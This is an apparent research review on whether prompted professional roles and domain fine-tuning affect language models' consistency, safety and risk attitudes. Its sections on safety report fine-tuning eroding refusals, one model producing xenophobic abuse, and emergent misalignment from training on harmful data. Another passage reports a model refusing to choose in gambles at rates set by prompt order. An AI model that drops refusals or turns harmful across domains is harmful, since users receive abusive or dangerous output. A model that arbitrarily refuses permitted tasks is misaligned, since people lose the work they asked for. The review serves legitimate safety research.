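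Companies often give their agents a name and a personality as well as a profession. If "Anna, a friendly biotechnology expert" performs worse than the general model, the cause may be the name or the friendliness rather than the profession. A company can easily check this by removing one detail at a time.

### Models in the role of an economist

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested models in the role of an economist, which also featured in Wen's most surprising result. It compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists on 885 propositions about topics such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45 and 65 per cent of the time. They were always told to act as "an expert academic economist", so the experiment can't show whether the role made their answers better, worse or no different.

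A smaller part of the paper suggests that the economist role allows very different answers. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 argue each proposition as three real economists with different outlooks, including John Cochrane and Emmanuel Saez. Software placed each argument on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement by comparing its wording with sample arguments for each position. The simulated Cochrane and Saez were at least three points apart on 24 per cent of the propositions. Some of that gap is probably measurement error, since the software's scores for arguments Claude gave in the ordinary economist role differed from Claude's chosen answers by 0.63 points on average.

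Still, the role "economist" covers people who would give a company opposite advice. An agent that reasoned about taxes like Cochrane in one conversation and like Saez in the next would be inconsistent, even though both answers suited its role. Gürdal and Torul asked each model about each proposition only once, so their data can't show how often this happens.

### Consistency across tasks and conversations

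Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, come closer to measuring this. They gave five open models various roles and had them answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and hold conversations, with five runs of each. For occupations, they classified each text into one of six occupational types. They then calculated how scattered the classifications were, on a scale from 0 (every text in the same type) to 1 (texts spread evenly over all six). If nine texts in ten fall into one type and the tenth into another, the score is 0.18.

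Occupations were among the steadier roles. They scored 0.21 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.23 in Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.38 in the smaller Ministral-8B (lower is steadier). A role had much less influence on traits it didn't mention. When the same three models were given an occupation but no politics, their political positions scored between 0.74 and 0.92, which means the positions were either scattered or too vague to classify.

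An agent can keep a steady professional voice and still make inconsistent decisions. The experiment also has no condition without a role, but Reusens and colleagues cite Shu and colleagues (2024), who compared responses with and without one and found that assigning a role made a model less consistent overall but more consistent on questions relevant to the role. If that holds for professional agents, a biotechnology expert could become more consistent about laboratory safety and less consistent about splitting a budget, so Wen's choice of task would put the expert at a disadvantage.

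The most informative experiment on newer models is by Ji and colleagues. They scored consistency across turns, meaning whether a model sticks to the facts, decisions and format it settled on earlier in a conversation. Giving the model a role raised this score by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lowered it by 4.8 for the older Llama-3.3-70B. But when Ji and colleagues rescored 200 pairs of conversations with three other AI judges, the direction of the effect varied between judges, so their data don't establish whether a role makes current models more or less consistent over a conversation.

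All eight models became worse at following explicit instructions when given a role. This is much firmer evidence, because a program can check it without an AI judge. The models mostly followed rules about an answer's format but more often broke rules about its content. A company that relies on such rules to keep its agent predictable should therefore test them again after adding a role.

### Does risk change the effect?

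The only direct evidence on accuracy is the contrast between emergencies and routine cases in *The Persona Paradox*, which counts against the simplest version of Wen's claim. The emergency roles improved accuracy on emergencies, where mistakes could do the most harm, but reduced it on routine cases. But the two groups differed in more than severity. The emergencies came from the records of one hospital unit and all involved suspected strokes, while the routine cases came from a separate collection based on symptoms. Both medical roles also belonged to an emergency department, so they suited the emergencies but not the routine cases.

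Testing a family-doctor role would help separate these explanations. If roles help more when more harm is possible, this role should also improve accuracy mainly on emergencies. If a role helps when it suits the setting, the model should do better on routine cases as a family doctor and perhaps miss more strokes. Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge that other medical roles may behave differently, but they didn't test any.

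There is even less evidence on consistency. None of these experiments measured repeatability or coherence at two levels of risk, with and without a role. Triage would be a good place to start, since researchers could repeat and reword each case and count how often the recommendation changed. They would need to compare cases that are equally close to the model's threshold for referral. If a model refers patients above a 9 per cent chance of illness, its recommendation will sometimes change for a patient it estimates at 10 per cent but almost never for one at 90 per cent, however harmful a mistake would be. Otherwise, a role that lowered the threshold could make the model look less consistent on mild cases and more consistent on severe ones, even if its decisions were no noisier than before.

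## Fine-tuning on a single domain

Fine-tuning a model for one profession can affect how it handles unrelated tasks. Researchers have measured side effects on general ability, safety and attitudes to risk. The losses are sometimes severe, but they depend heavily on the training method, and further training on general material can cause similar losses. There is almost no direct evidence about coherence, which is what Wen's claim is about.

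### General ability

Shenfeld and colleagues based their case for reinforcement learning mainly on experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge and coding. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned its new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest when the model was trained on mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

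Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. The model practises on its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by running the chemistry task with two more methods. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and the model forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. The other used right and wrong answers from outside sources, and the model forgot roughly as much as with supervised fine-tuning. Practice on the model's own answers therefore seems to be what protects its old abilities.

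In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) apply this idea by changing the training data but not the training method. Their program takes an expert's worked answer and repeatedly has the model rewrite parts of it. It discards any rewrite that no longer reaches the right result, and tends to keep those that the model would have been likely to produce unaided. They prove that, in an idealised version of this procedure, no round of rewriting can increase the KL divergence between the data and the model's own output distribution. In chemistry, supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced higher accuracy and less forgetting than fine-tuning on the originals.

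Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that a model has to train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons used overly aggressive settings for supervised fine-tuning, which made it look worse than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions, and measured forgetting across nine kinds of general ability. In one tool-use comparison, a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each update) lowered the new-task score by about 1 point but preserved about 9 points of general ability.

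They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers, using as its teacher a copy of itself that is given the expert's answer. They chose each method's settings to weight learning and retention equally, and the table shows the results in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: general loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: general loss |
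|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

In chemistry and tool use, the model learned a great deal and forgot little with either supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation. Choosing the settings for chemistry accuracy alone would have added 2.2 points to the supervised model's gain in chemistry and 7.1 points to its drop in general performance. The bar exam, the task closest to a profession, was harder. With the drop in general performance limited to 3 points, supervised fine-tuning could raise the bar exam score by only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation.

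These results conflict less with Shenfeld and colleagues' than the titles suggest. In chemistry and tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning preserved some old ability until the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues show how much old ability a model can keep if the developer stops training before that point. Their main experiments didn't include mathematics as the new task, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the steepest losses of old ability there.

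A low learning rate isn't always safer, though. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), four models of about a billion weights each kept more general ability at lower rates, which supports Joshi and colleagues. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-14B-Base, which was fine-tuned on worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, its instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2 to 54.3 per cent at the higher learning rate and to 40.5 per cent at the lower one. The model also learned less at the lower rate. It was a base model, not yet trained as an assistant, so the result may not apply to a company that starts from a finished model.

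Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly steady. In budget experiments, a fine-tuned agent might therefore do worse when it has to write out an allocation than when it picks one from a list, even if its priorities haven't changed.

Developers can't easily predict such losses. Neither the size of the change in the weights nor the error on the new task distinguished the training runs that caused severe forgetting from those that didn't. Developers therefore have to test old abilities directly, but a few tests can be enough. Three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

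### Is the profession to blame?

When a model forgets after legal training, the cause may be the legal material or further training of any kind. The best evidence on this is in *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026). *CapTrack* compares seven models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, before and after training on legal and medical material, using 28 benchmarks. It reports relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as a loss of 10 per cent.

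Common tests of general knowledge and instruction following missed much of the damage. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on both (by 0.4 and 0.7 per cent respectively), but its performance across languages dropped by 16.4 per cent.

Some of the other losses are closer to what users would call inconsistency. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, the Llama models scored 16.6 per cent lower on keeping track of facts and commitments over a conversation, and the Gemma models 10.2 per cent lower. The Gemma models' willingness to answer requests that left out a necessary detail also fell by 54.9 per cent. But supervised fine-tuning also made answers shorter and less varied in length, so an agent can sound more consistent while getting worse at sticking to what it said earlier.

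The training method also made a large difference here. Thede and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered the average score by 2.71 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 12.66 per cent. By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, which also learns from right and wrong answers supplied from outside, caused as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Unlike SimPO, DPO measures each change in the model's preferences against the original model, which probably helps keep the new model close to it. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation based on KL divergence.

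To find out whether legal material was the cause, Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models again on the same amount of general material from Tulu 3, a public collection. The general version was no safer overall. It forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning but handled reworded questions better, and most other differences were similarly mixed. The supervised part of the legal mixture was already half general material, which might have hidden an effect of the legal material, but results were also mixed when they removed the general half. Thede and colleagues conclude that domain specificity as such does not cause forgetting.

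This makes it harder to attribute the losses reported in the forgetting literature to specialisation, including the large average loss that *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports. These losses are evidence that training can degrade a model, but they don't separate the effect of specialising from the effect of training in general. To isolate specialisation, an experiment needs to compare the specialist with a second version of the model that received the same amount of training on varied material. Most experiments compare the specialist only with the original model before fine-tuning.

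Limiting how much training can change the model is also only a partial solution. Thede and colleagues tried blending the new weights with the old ones and, separately, training only a small add-on to the weights. Both methods reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the gains on legal tasks.

### Safety scores and repeatability

Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general collections of questions and answers, then sent them 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score, which is the share of these requests that a model fulfils, rose substantially for both models with either collection.

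The size of the rise depended partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, two Llama models that differed only in their seed scored 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through the same data. The second fulfilled about 40 more of the 440 requests. A company that trained only one model could therefore judge its safety quite differently depending on the seed.

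Repeated tests of a single model also generally gave a wider spread of scores after fine-tuning than before, which is fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning can reduce repeatability. Part of the effect may arise because a model that refuses half the time has more room to vary than one that almost always refuses. But users still experience the inconsistency. When asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user the first time and produced xenophobic abuse the second.

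None of this training was professional, so it can't show that training for a profession makes a model more harmful. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness rose far less than after training on human answers. This suggests that the new content caused the damage, rather than the mechanics of training. The result also fits the finding that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service lowered its harmfulness score, perhaps because the company adds safeguards.

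Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on healthcare, law and finance. The experiment had 216 runs, with three random seeds for each combination of model, domain, type of data and training method. One test, TruthfulQA, scores models from 0 to 1 on whether they prefer true answers over common misconceptions. The other counted how many of 200 harmful requests the model failed to refuse. The table gives the average results after standard fine-tuning on unaltered data.

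| Model and domain | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Not refused before | Not refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 0.531 | 0.462 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | 0.531 | 0.523 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 0.531 | 0.475 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 0.434 | 0.408 | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, law | 0.434 | 0.456 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 0.434 | 0.456 | 8.5% | 11.2% |

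Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after training on healthcare and finance, while Llama's rose by about 0.02 after training on law and finance. Financial training therefore had opposite effects on the two models, and no general rule about specialisation predicts both results. The third model, TinyLlama, changed little on TruthfulQA. It had refused none of the harmful requests before training, so the safety test could hardly detect any harm from the training.

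Because of a scoring error, an earlier version of the paper greatly overstated the effect of legal training on Llama's refusals. It reported that Llama's failure rate on harmful requests rose from 13.0 to 70.2 per cent. The scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but after training the model wrote them with a curly one, so the program counted these refusals as failures. Once Paramkusham corrected this, the rise was from 8.5 to 10.2 per cent. Wen's unusually low CCEI scores should also be checked for scoring errors.

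Paramkusham also tried to protect the models by mixing in conversations from a public dataset of answers that people had preferred. This made matters worse on average, and its effect varied widely between runs. Three runs of Gemma on finance, identical except for their seeds, failed to refuse 2, 15 and 69.5 per cent of harmful requests. Most of the preferred answers in the dataset were helpful replies rather than refusals, so they may have taught the model to comply.

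This failed remedy also serves as an accidental control. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on those general conversations alone, its failure rate rose from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent, about twice the rate after healthcare training. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in length and in which weights they changed, but it agrees with Thede and colleagues' result that general data can do as much harm as professional data.

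### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training data can weaken a model's refusals and, worse, make it behave harmfully outside the domain it was trained on. Fraser and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because the broad change in behaviour emerged from narrow training. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice can have the same effect, which makes the problem more relevant to professional specialisation.

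One possible explanation is Marks and colleagues' idea that training draws out and refines a character. Suppose a model learns from thousands of answers in which an adviser recommends a dangerous dose or a ruinous investment. It could learn only to give bad advice about medicine or money. But it could also learn a simpler lesson that fits the examples, which is to act like an adviser who doesn't care what happens to the person asking. It will then apply that lesson to questions about relationships or politics as well. Zhao and colleagues found that some trained habits spread to other prompts and others don't, which suggests that the result will depend on how close the new character is to the model's default one.

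Models don't learn this lesson from ordinary specialisation, because the training examples show an adviser trying to help. The difference is visible in how often models refuse harmful requests after training. Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024), cited by Fraser and colleagues, trained several open models on deliberately harmful examples. The original models had refused every unsafe instruction, but the trained versions refused only about 1 per cent. Paramkusham's healthcare version of Gemma still refused 88 per cent. The models and tests differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

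Paramkusham also found that models trained on flawed data were not consistently less truthful or less safe than those trained on clean data. In half of the 216 runs, about 60 per cent of the training examples contained misleading statements, and some of these also had shuffled options or a contradictory sentence. Most of the altered examples still trained the model to give the right answer, so it was learning to ignore a distraction rather than to mislead someone.

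A company can't assume that its own data are safe for fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues cite work showing that even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset can reduce safety. A medical dataset scraped from the internet might well contain some dangerous advice, so the company would need to check for it.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the problem Wen describes. An agent that spent every budget on the same harmful product would satisfy GARP, so a test of coherence would not detect its misalignment.

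### Attitudes to risk

Developers can also fine-tune a model to have a particular attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) first tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by asking them to make decisions as various invented people. Both models could identify in general terms which people were likely to be cautious, but when choosing between gambles and sure payments, they behaved in nearly the same way whichever person they were playing.

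Liu and colleagues described these choices with prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses. A gain of *x* dollars has a value of *x*^α, and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −*λx*^β, where *λ* sets how heavily losses weigh. At *λ* = 2, losing one dollar hurts twice as much as winning one pleases, so *λ* should be higher for a cautious person than for a bold one.

Before training, Llama's average *λ* was 0.32 for characters who were cautious about both gains and losses and 0.42 for characters who were bold about both, the reverse of the expected order. Liu and colleagues then used DPO on pairs of statements, such as one in favour of risky bets and one against, to train the model to choose which statement suited each character. Afterwards, *λ* was 0.55 for the cautious characters and 0.16 for the bold ones. The training data contained statements about risk rather than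 gambles, so the effect transferred to a different kind of task.

The result was still far from human caution. With a *λ* of 0.55, a cautious character would mind losing a dollar only about half as much as it enjoyed winning one. The training labels were also questionable because the models themselves had predicted them for each person. When Liu and colleagues first tried this method, Llama classed 94.5 per cent of women as risk-averse but only 24.5 per cent of men. Fine-tuning on such labels could make a model apply a stereotype more reliably.

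Fine-tuning didn't lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama's score went from 0.679 to 0.680 and OLMo's stayed at 0.616. This is encouraging, but MMLU is multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests are the least sensitive to forgetting.

The experiment also does not show whether the choices became more or less coherent. For each gamble, the prompt listed sure payments from highest to lowest, and the model had to accept or reject each one. An incoherent chooser might reject a sure $159 and then accept a sure $141. The prompt ruled this out by requiring exactly one switch from accepting to rejecting, so Liu and colleagues could measure where the model switched but not whether it would have contradicted itself without this rule.

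In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). All the models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. The researchers then fine-tuned one open model directly towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

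A simple formula illustrates such a target. An investment's score is its expected return minus *γ*/2 times the square of its standard deviation, where *γ* is the degree of risk aversion. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between an investment with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with a 12 per cent return and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. When *γ* is 2, the scores are 0.04 and 0.08, so the agent should take the riskier investment. When *γ* is 6, they are 0.02 and 0, so it should take the safer one. The scores are equal when *γ* is about 4.7.

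This experiment supports the argument that specialisation can give an agent a fixed priority. But the researchers trained the model on an explicit objective, which professional training seldom includes. A collection of biotechnology papers doesn't specify how much research time to give up for safety, so the model has to infer the balance from examples that may conflict.

Before any such training, Buchanan and Foster also found that the models ranked investments consistently, with few or no circular preferences. However, moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. The model usually still preferred the same option, so these changes would alter a decision only when two options were nearly equal. A test of a fine-tuned specialist should therefore include close choices,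 because easy ones could hide a loss of consistency.

### Coherence before and after training

No published study appears to have measured GARP or the CCEI in a language model before and after professional fine-tuning. Wen tested only prompted roles. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that training on economic problems brought wider gains in strategic reasoning, which counts against the idea that specialising must narrow a model. But a model could become better at predicting opponents in strategic games and still spend its budget in contradictory ways.

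*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that had run GARP tests on models trained with newer methods for learning human preferences. The standard method assumes that a single score can rank all possible answers, which is a stronger assumption than GARP. The newer methods relax this assumption so that they can represent people who disagree, but it isn't known whether relaxing it in training makes a model's own choices less coherent.

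*GARP-EFM* (2026) fine-tunes Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP. The paper reports CCEI scores, but they describe the 154 real consumers whose purchases the model had to predict. Fine-tuning improved the predictions for 121 of them, which shows that a model can learn the pattern of coherent choice well enough to forecast other people's shopping. The paper doesn't test how fine-tuning affects the consistency of a language-model agent, because Chronos-2 isn't a language model and made no purchases of its own.

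A proper test would compare three versions of one model: the original, one trained on professional material, and one trained on the same amount of general material. All three would face the same budgets under the same neutral prompt. If both trained versions became less coherent, the likely cause would be further training itself. If only the professional version did, that would be the first good evidence from fine-tuning for Wen's claim. The test would also need several training runs of each trained version, because results from Fraser and colleagues and from Paramkusham show how much two runs of the same recipe can differ.

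Until then, the closest evidence comes from forecasting, where coherence applies to probabilities instead of purchases. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. At those probabilities, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1 whatever the weather. Andrews calls such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a model's probabilities are coherent only if nobody can construct one against it.

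Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of real forecasts. Although the training didn't target consistency, the model's probabilities became harder to exploit in this way. Training for one kind of expert work made this model more coherent, probably because contradictory forecasts can't all be accurate. Biotechnology training, by contrast, doesn't reward dividing a budget consistently unless the developer adds a reward for it.

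## Consistency as stakes and risk rise

If a specialised agent becomes erratic when more is at stake, that supports Wen's claim about high risk only if the general model stays steadier in the same conditions. Most leading general models now give almost the same answer every time they face a small, simple gamble. Many also become more cautious as the payoffs grow, even when they haven't been assigned a profession. A model can become more cautious without contradicting itself, so a fair test has to distinguish caution from inconsistency.

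### What a gamble is worth to a model

Mikaelson and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured caution through certainty equivalents. In their basic task, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing at even odds. The sure amount was a whole number of tokens from 5 to 15, and the model faced each of the eleven choices 50 times.

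Most models take the gamble when the sure amount is low and refuse it when the sure amount is high. To locate the switch, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of taking the sure amount = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*u*))

Here *u* is where the sure amount falls between the gamble's lower payoff (*u* = 0) and its higher payoff (*u* = 1). The curve crosses 50 per cent at *u* = −β₀/β₁, and converting that back to tokens gives the certainty equivalent. A model that chooses the gamble over 9 sure tokens but not over 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which is as close to risk-neutral as whole tokens allow.

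Mikaelson and colleagues use "stability" to mean repeatability and "consistency" to mean cross-task stability. They count a change of stakes as a change of task, so when they call models inconsistent across stakes, they mean that the models' degree of caution changes, not that their choices conflict.

### Repeatability on a small gamble

The table shows how many tokens each model's certainty equivalent moved on the gamble worth ten tokens on average. The first row gives standard deviations, and the others give the largest differences between versions of the task. The figures for rewordings and added sentences leave out the most divergent fifth of the versions.

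| What varied | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.312 |
| Wording (37 versions) | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.860 |
| An added sentence (31 versions) | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.907 |
| Order of the two options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Choices shown together or separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Answer format | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0.431 |

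Larger numbers in the table mean less repeatability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least repeatable of the four models. One sentence in the paper calls it "substantially more stable" than the rest, which is the opposite of what the table shows. Its answers to an identical prompt varied by only about 3 per cent of the gamble's average payoff, but showing it all eleven choices together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by nearly 15 per cent of that average.

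Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option came first. Neither the size nor the spread of a gamble explained its refusals.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the other models are so repeatable because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer regardless of how the question is worded. As OpenAI's full-size models became more repeatable, they also became more risk-neutral, with their certainty equivalent rising from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

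Older models could usually work out the average too, but they more often based their answers on the details of a story instead. Among answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. A model that ignores the story might also ignore a professional role, in which case the role would neither make it inconsistent nor make it much of a specialist.

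### Scenarios with one clear norm

Models can also give repeatable answers without calculating averages. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. In three of them, a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording these moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs. In three others, the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of that distance.

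The models were about equally cautious in both groups, so caution didn't cause the difference. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is most consistent when the scenario leaves it only one defensible rule. If a bridge will close below some threshold, the rule is to stay above it. If the only risk is that revenue falls, the model has to decide each time whether to maximise revenue or hold back, and a slightly different prompt can change its decision.

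Six scenarios is a small sample, and some of the rewording added real information. In some scenarios, most of the change in answers came from an added sentence that told the model to maximise a particular quantity, which is a good reason for a model to change its answer.

Still, if the explanation is right, a specialised agent told to "never exceed the laboratory's safety limit" should behave more consistently than one told to "balance safety, ethics and research priorities", especially when the limit is close. Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't vary professional roles.

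### From $10 to $10 million

The researchers raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million and offered 41 sure amounts at each level, again 50 times each. The prompt stated the average payoff, so the models didn't have to calculate it. The table shows how much less than the average payoff each model would accept as a sure amount.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
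| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million over a gamble worth $10 million on average. The two open models stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality throughout.

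A model could be highly repeatable on the small gamble and still show this drift. Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost no spread in the token task, yet its discount roughly tripled.

Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the four leading models responded to stakes and the two open ones didn't. The leading models may be copying people, who also tend to become more cautious when real payoffs grow, or their safety training may have taught them to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences. Either cause would affect a general model before anyone specialised it.

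### Caution and contradiction

A single fixed objective can explain an agent that is neutral about $10 and cautious about $10 million. Suppose it scores winnings of *x* dollars as

1 − e^(−*x*/15,000,000)

and chooses whatever has the highest average score. For a gamble that pays $5 or $15, its certainty equivalent is $10 to within a hundredth of a cent. For one that pays $5 million or $15 million, it is about $9.18 million, a discount of 8 per cent. These are close to GPT-5.6 Sol's results at the two ends of the range, so its drift towards caution isn't evidence of incoherence.

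An agent contradicts itself if, for example, it chooses the large gamble over a sure $9.4 million in one conversation but chooses a sure $9 million over the same gamble in another. It presumably also prefers $9.4 million to $9 million, so its preferences run in a circle. Someone could offer it the gamble for its $9.4 million, then $9 million for the gamble, leaving it $400,000 poorer. Mikaelson and colleagues measured repeatability on the token gamble, so their results don't show whether such reversals become more common as the stakes rise.

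Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment gives some evidence that risk aversion and inconsistent preferences are separate traits. They scored each model from 0 to 1 for transitivity, the absence of circular preferences. Ministral 3 8B was the most risk-averse of the twelve models and scored 0.994. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, although its measured risk aversion was about a third of Ministral's.

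Coherence also didn't fall steadily as caution rose in their tests of Llama-3.1-8B. The nearly risk-neutral fine-tuned version scored 1.000 for transitivity, the moderately cautious one scored 0.958, and the original model, the most cautious of the three, scored 0.994. But the researchers varied the return and spread of investments, not the amount of money at stake, so they couldn't test whether larger sums produce more contradictions.

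### When higher stakes lowered coherence

Wang and colleagues tested higher stakes by multiplying the returns in their budget tasks by 10, 100 and 1,000, assigning no role beyond the standard "human decision maker". Qwen2.5-7B's mean CCEI fell at every step.

| Returns multiplied by | Risk task | Social task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

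All the drops from the original stakes were statistically significant except the one from 0.994 to 0.991. At the highest stakes, Qwen's score in the risk task was much closer to that of random choice (about 0.72 on tests of this design) than to full coherence.

Qwen must have divided its points differently when the stakes rose, and in ways that conflicted. Multiplying both returns by 1,000 makes every bundle 1,000 times as large and cuts the price of each unit to a thousandth, so the same divisions of points would have produced the same CCEI. Growing caution can't explain the fall, because each set of 25 rounds used one scale, and an agent that simply became more careful at that scale would still have made 25 compatible choices.

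Wang and colleagues report no such decline for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.1-8B, though they show these results only in a graph. Small size alone doesn't seem to cause the decline, because Llama is about as small as Qwen.

The higher stakes may not have been the cause, either. The prompt included a worked example in which a point returned 0.8 or 0.2 dollars, and the researchers didn't scale it up. At the highest stakes, Qwen's prompt therefore contained an example with returns of less than a dollar, followed by a question with returns a thousand times larger. This mismatch may have disrupted its answers, or Qwen may handle large numbers badly. Removing the example at normal stakes made no significant difference in the risk task, but a misleading example could do more harm than a missing one.

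A simple control would separate these explanations. Researchers could state the returns in cents, so that the numbers are 100 times as large but the money is the same. If Qwen's score still fell, the larger numbers would be the cause. Researchers could also keep the numbers small but state the returns in thousands of dollars. If the score fell then, Qwen would be responding to the stakes.

Whatever the cause, this result is a reason for caution about Wen's claim. The CCEI of a model with no profession fell by 0.178 when only the stakes changed. If Wang and colleagues had tested Qwen only as a mathematician, readers could easily have mistaken the same fall for an effect of specialisation.

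### Drones, patients and poker

A gamble comes with known odds, but a professional agent usually has to judge the danger for itself. Sun and colleagues had each model rate the danger from 0 to 100 and decide what to do in drone, triage and investment tasks, though in the drone task it gave its rating only after the flight. They sorted the decisions into five levels, from most cautious to boldest. To check repeatability, they ran each task 30 times at low, moderate and high risk, and cleared the model's memory between runs.

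For similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7 per cent of the time on average. Grok 4 did so 80.3 per cent of the time, and only 66 per cent in triage. Its decisions about the drone and the patients varied most at moderate and high risk. A general model can therefore become less repeatable as danger rises, but this wasn't the usual pattern among the six models.

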